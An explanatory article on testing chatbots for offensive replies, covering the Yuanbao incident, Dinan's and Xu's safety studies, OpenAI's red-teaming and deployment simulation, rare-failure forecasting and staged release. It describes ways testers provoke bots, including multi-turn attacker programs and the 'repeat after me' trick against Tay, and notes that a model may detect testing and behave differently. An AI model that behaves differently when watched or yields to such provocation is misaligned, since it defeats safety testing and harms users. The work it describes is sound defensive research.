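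Tencent promised an investigation and technical upgrades. About six weeks later, Yuanbao put an obscenity in a man's New Year picture in place of a wish for a smooth career. He had made about five requests, none with a forbidden word, and the earlier pictures had been disappointing but harmless, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026). The obscenity may have got through because a filter that reads only text would miss words drawn inside a picture. Tencent blamed its handling of long conversations but doesn't seem to have explained whether this fault was related to the earlier one.

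### Software that marks the tests

Reading 10,000 test replies is tedious, so developers use software to find the bad ones, but it misses many. Dinan and colleagues measured these misses in 2021, when they published a set of tests for chatbots.

"Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI" separates three kinds of harm. In the "Instigator (Tay) effect", the chatbot produces harmful content itself. In the "Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect", named after an early chatbot that reflected users' statements back to them, it agrees with something harmful that the user wrote. In the "Impostor effect", it gives unsafe advice in a serious situation such as a medical emergency. The paper offers no test for unsafe advice, because its authors knew of no public tool that could detect such situations in conversations with a chatbot. BabyQ's "No" doesn't fit any of the three effects well, so a chatbot could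 pass all the paper's tests and still cause a political scandal.

To test for the Tay effect, Dinan and colleagues gave five chatbots 180 inputs of each of four types: friendly small talk, real posts from Twitter, offensive messages, and conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot. They then checked the replies with three tools: the word list C4's developers had used to filter web pages, a classifier trained on dialogue, and Perspective.

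The tools rarely agreed. When the chatbot DialoGPT answered offensive messages, the classifier flagged 42% of its replies, Perspective 18% and the word list less than 1%. The three tools never all flagged the same reply. Some of the classifier's flags were wrong. In the friendly setting, for example, it flagged a reply in which a bot said it preferred whiskey to wine.

The researchers also ran the tools on 500 messages that people had already labelled as safe or unsafe. The results make it possible to correct the rule of three. If a tool catches only a share c of offensive replies, then n tests without a flag give an upper limit of about

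3/(c × n)

The last column of the table applies this to 10,000 tests and a million conversations a day.

| Tool | Unsafe messages caught | Flags that were correct | Failures a day that 10,000 tests without a flag allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 6.9% | 93.8% | about 4,300 |
| Perspective | 34.6% | 82.4% | about 870 |
| Dialogue classifier | 49.3% | 70.4% | about 610 |
| A perfect tool | 100% | 100% | 300 |

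The labelled messages came from attempts to provoke chatbots and were often subtle, so the tools would probably catch a larger share of crude insults. Current classifiers are also better. But if a company counts only swearwords, a fairly nasty chatbot can still get a perfect score.

A small change in wording can also reverse a bot's reply. In the test for the Yea-sayer effect, a version of BlenderBot replied "I know, right?" to the statement that women are usually foolish. When the statement began with "I think" and left out "usually", the bot disagreed. A tester who tried only the second version would have missed the problem.

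Dinan and colleagues describe their tools as a first check that can find errors but can't prove there are none. The tests are in English, and most of the people who labelled the data were in the United States.

### Paying people to provoke a chatbot

Developers can find more failures by hiring people to provoke them. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), workers tried to get unsafe replies from several chatbots in 5,784 conversations of 14 turns each. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

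Many workers started by swearing at the bot, which was little help because existing classifiers already recognised swearing. The researchers then changed the instructions to suggest asking open questions about sensitive subjects. After that, the bots' replies became more offensive even though the workers' own messages became less so.

Workers also got more bad replies as they did more of the tasks and as each conversation went on. The odds of a bad reply rose by about 15% with each further message, or more than fivefold between the second message and the fourteenth. Xu and colleagues think the workers were discovering the particular bot's weaknesses. A test of single questions would miss this increase.

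The researchers used these conversations to train a new classifier, which checked both the user's messages and the bot's replies. If it flagged either, the bot changed the subject, for example to Cheetos. The researchers compared this method with other defences for BlenderBot on 180 further conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot. They also asked people to compare ordinary conversations held with each version and choose which bot they would rather talk to for a long time.

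| Defence | Acceptable replies when provoked | Ordinary replies that changed the subject | People who preferred it to the undefended bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Training the bot to change the subject | 75.6% | 0.0% | 46% |
| Avoiding politics, religion and other topics | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| Ordinary safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| Classifier trained on the workers' conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
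| The same classifier plus avoiding topics | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

Only the version that avoided topics without a safety classifier was significantly less popular than the undefended bot. The style of deflection also mattered, as people liked a bot less when it was trained to give one bland apology, while a sudden change of subject made no significant difference. Making a bot safer therefore didn't have to make conversation much worse, at least for small talk.

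The classifier trained on the workers' conversations had an advantage because the test conversations came from the same kind of exercise. It would probably do worse against attackers with new ideas. Even with that advantage, the bot gave unacceptable replies in ten of the 180 conversations.

### What laboratories test now

The chatbots in those studies were tiny by current standards, and the tests would be too easy for today's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's earlier tests were also too easy. OpenAI now uses difficult conversations based on real ones, including cases that its existing models handled badly. GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety tests and was less likely to refuse harmless requests.

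OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use. The company chose the conversations for their difficulty, so the results can be used to compare two models but not to predict how many users will get an insult.

Attacker programs now do much of the work that Xu's paid workers did. They adjust their attacks over several turns in response to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. In another set of tests, half the attacks came from an attacker program whose output OpenAI hadn't used for training, which helps show whether the defences work against unfamiliar attacks. But that set covers biology, violence and hacking, so it is weak evidence about insults.

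OpenAI later added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". One reason is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The tests can also contain mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions nearly three weeks after publication because it had set up the test wrongly.

OpenAI replays past conversations to estimate how often a fault will occur in practice. It deletes one of an older model's replies from a conversation and has the new model write a replacement. Because real users wrote the messages, the mix of polite, rude and peculiar requests is much more realistic than in an invented test.

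*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, its method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a type of bad behaviour would become more or less common, counting only types whose frequency changed by at least half. But the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). On a service that sends 200 million replies a day, a fault just below that limit would appear nearly 1,000 times a day. The old conversations it uses also can't include tricks that users invent after the launch.

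Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A model that answers a message safely once might answer it badly one time in 10,000. They estimate the probability of a bad answer to each test message and look at how it grows among the riskiest messages. In their formula, each tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same constant.

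Suppose the riskiest of 100 messages typically gets a bad reply one time in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one in 1,000. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3, so each tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. The logarithm would be −2.25 for 10,000 messages and about −1.69 for 100,000. The company could therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 messages to get a bad reply about one time in 50, compared with one in 1,000 for the riskiest of its 1,000 test messages.

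When the researchers used 900 messages to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Those forecasts concerned instructions for making dangerous substances, but a company could apply the method to insults if it can measure their probability. The method relies on the ten riskiest test messages, so an unlucky sample can make the forecasts inaccurate. It also can't predict failures on kinds of messages that the testers never tried.

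### Testing again after every change

It takes far fewer tests to find a common failure than a rare one. If a chatbot fails in 1% of hostile conversations, 300 such conversations have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. The worst scandals probably came from common failures. One tester typing "repeat after me" could have found Tay's weakness. xAI identified the instructions behind Grok's July 2025 posts by removing parts of the system and testing it again, so similar tests before the update would probably have revealed the problem.

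These tests have to cover the finished product. OpenAI runs its difficult conversations without the product's extra safeguards, to make sure the model itself is safe. That is sensible, but a model that passes can still misbehave when somebody gives it a reckless system prompt. A company should therefore repeat a set of hostile conversations, including all its past failures, whenever it changes the prompt, a filter or the surrounding code. OpenAI already does this with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

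A fixed set of test questions becomes less useful as developers correct the failures it reveals, so the company also needs new testers who try to provoke bad replies. Some of them should know the politics of the country where the chatbot will run. A test designed in California to catch insults and slurs would probably have left out questions about the Communist Party, which a tester in Beijing would have thought to ask BabyQ.

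The company also has to act on the test results. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block GPT-6 Astra models from wider use as coding agents inside the company. It did so because of the models' hacking skills and ability to act on their own, not because of offensive language. A company could similarly require a chatbot to pass tests that use hostile conversations before release, though the tests could still miss a rare insult.

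### Gradual release and monitoring

If tests can't find every rare failure, some users will encounter one, and a gradual release limits how many do. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation in 10,000, and the company first releases it to 1% of its users, who have 10,000 conversations a day. There will be about one failure a day, compared with about 100 if everyone had access, and a 95% chance of at least one failure within three days. If the chatbot fails in only one conversation in a million, reaching the same 95% chance would take 300 days, so a short trial offers little protection against replies like Gemini's. The first users may also be less likely to provoke offensive replies,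 since a business with early access to a model is unlikely to spend much time asking it about Hitler.

The company also has to notice the failures, and user complaints are a poor guide. Judging by paid raters' assessments, Meta's BlenderBot 3 sent about ten times as many inappropriate messages as users flagged. A classifier can check every reply, but when offensive replies are rare, most of its flags will be false alarms.

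False alarms matter less if the company watches for changes in the number of flags. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day, 1,000 of them offensive. A filter that catches 95% of offensive replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 456 flags an hour. If a bad update increased the offensive replies to 10,000 a day, the filter would raise about 808. An automatic alarm could detect that jump within an hour or so, before anyone had read any of the replies. This would work for a sudden outbreak like Grok's, but one more insult like the one Reddy received would not noticeably change the number of flags.

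When testing misses such replies, quick withdrawal limits the damage. Tay was online for 16 hours, and the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts were also active for 16 hours. If Tay tweeted at a steady rate, stopping it after one hour would have prevented about 87,000 of its 93,000 tweets. A company can quickly restore an earlier system prompt if it has kept a tested copy. Replacing a faulty model takes more preparation, because the previous version has to be ready to run for millions of users.
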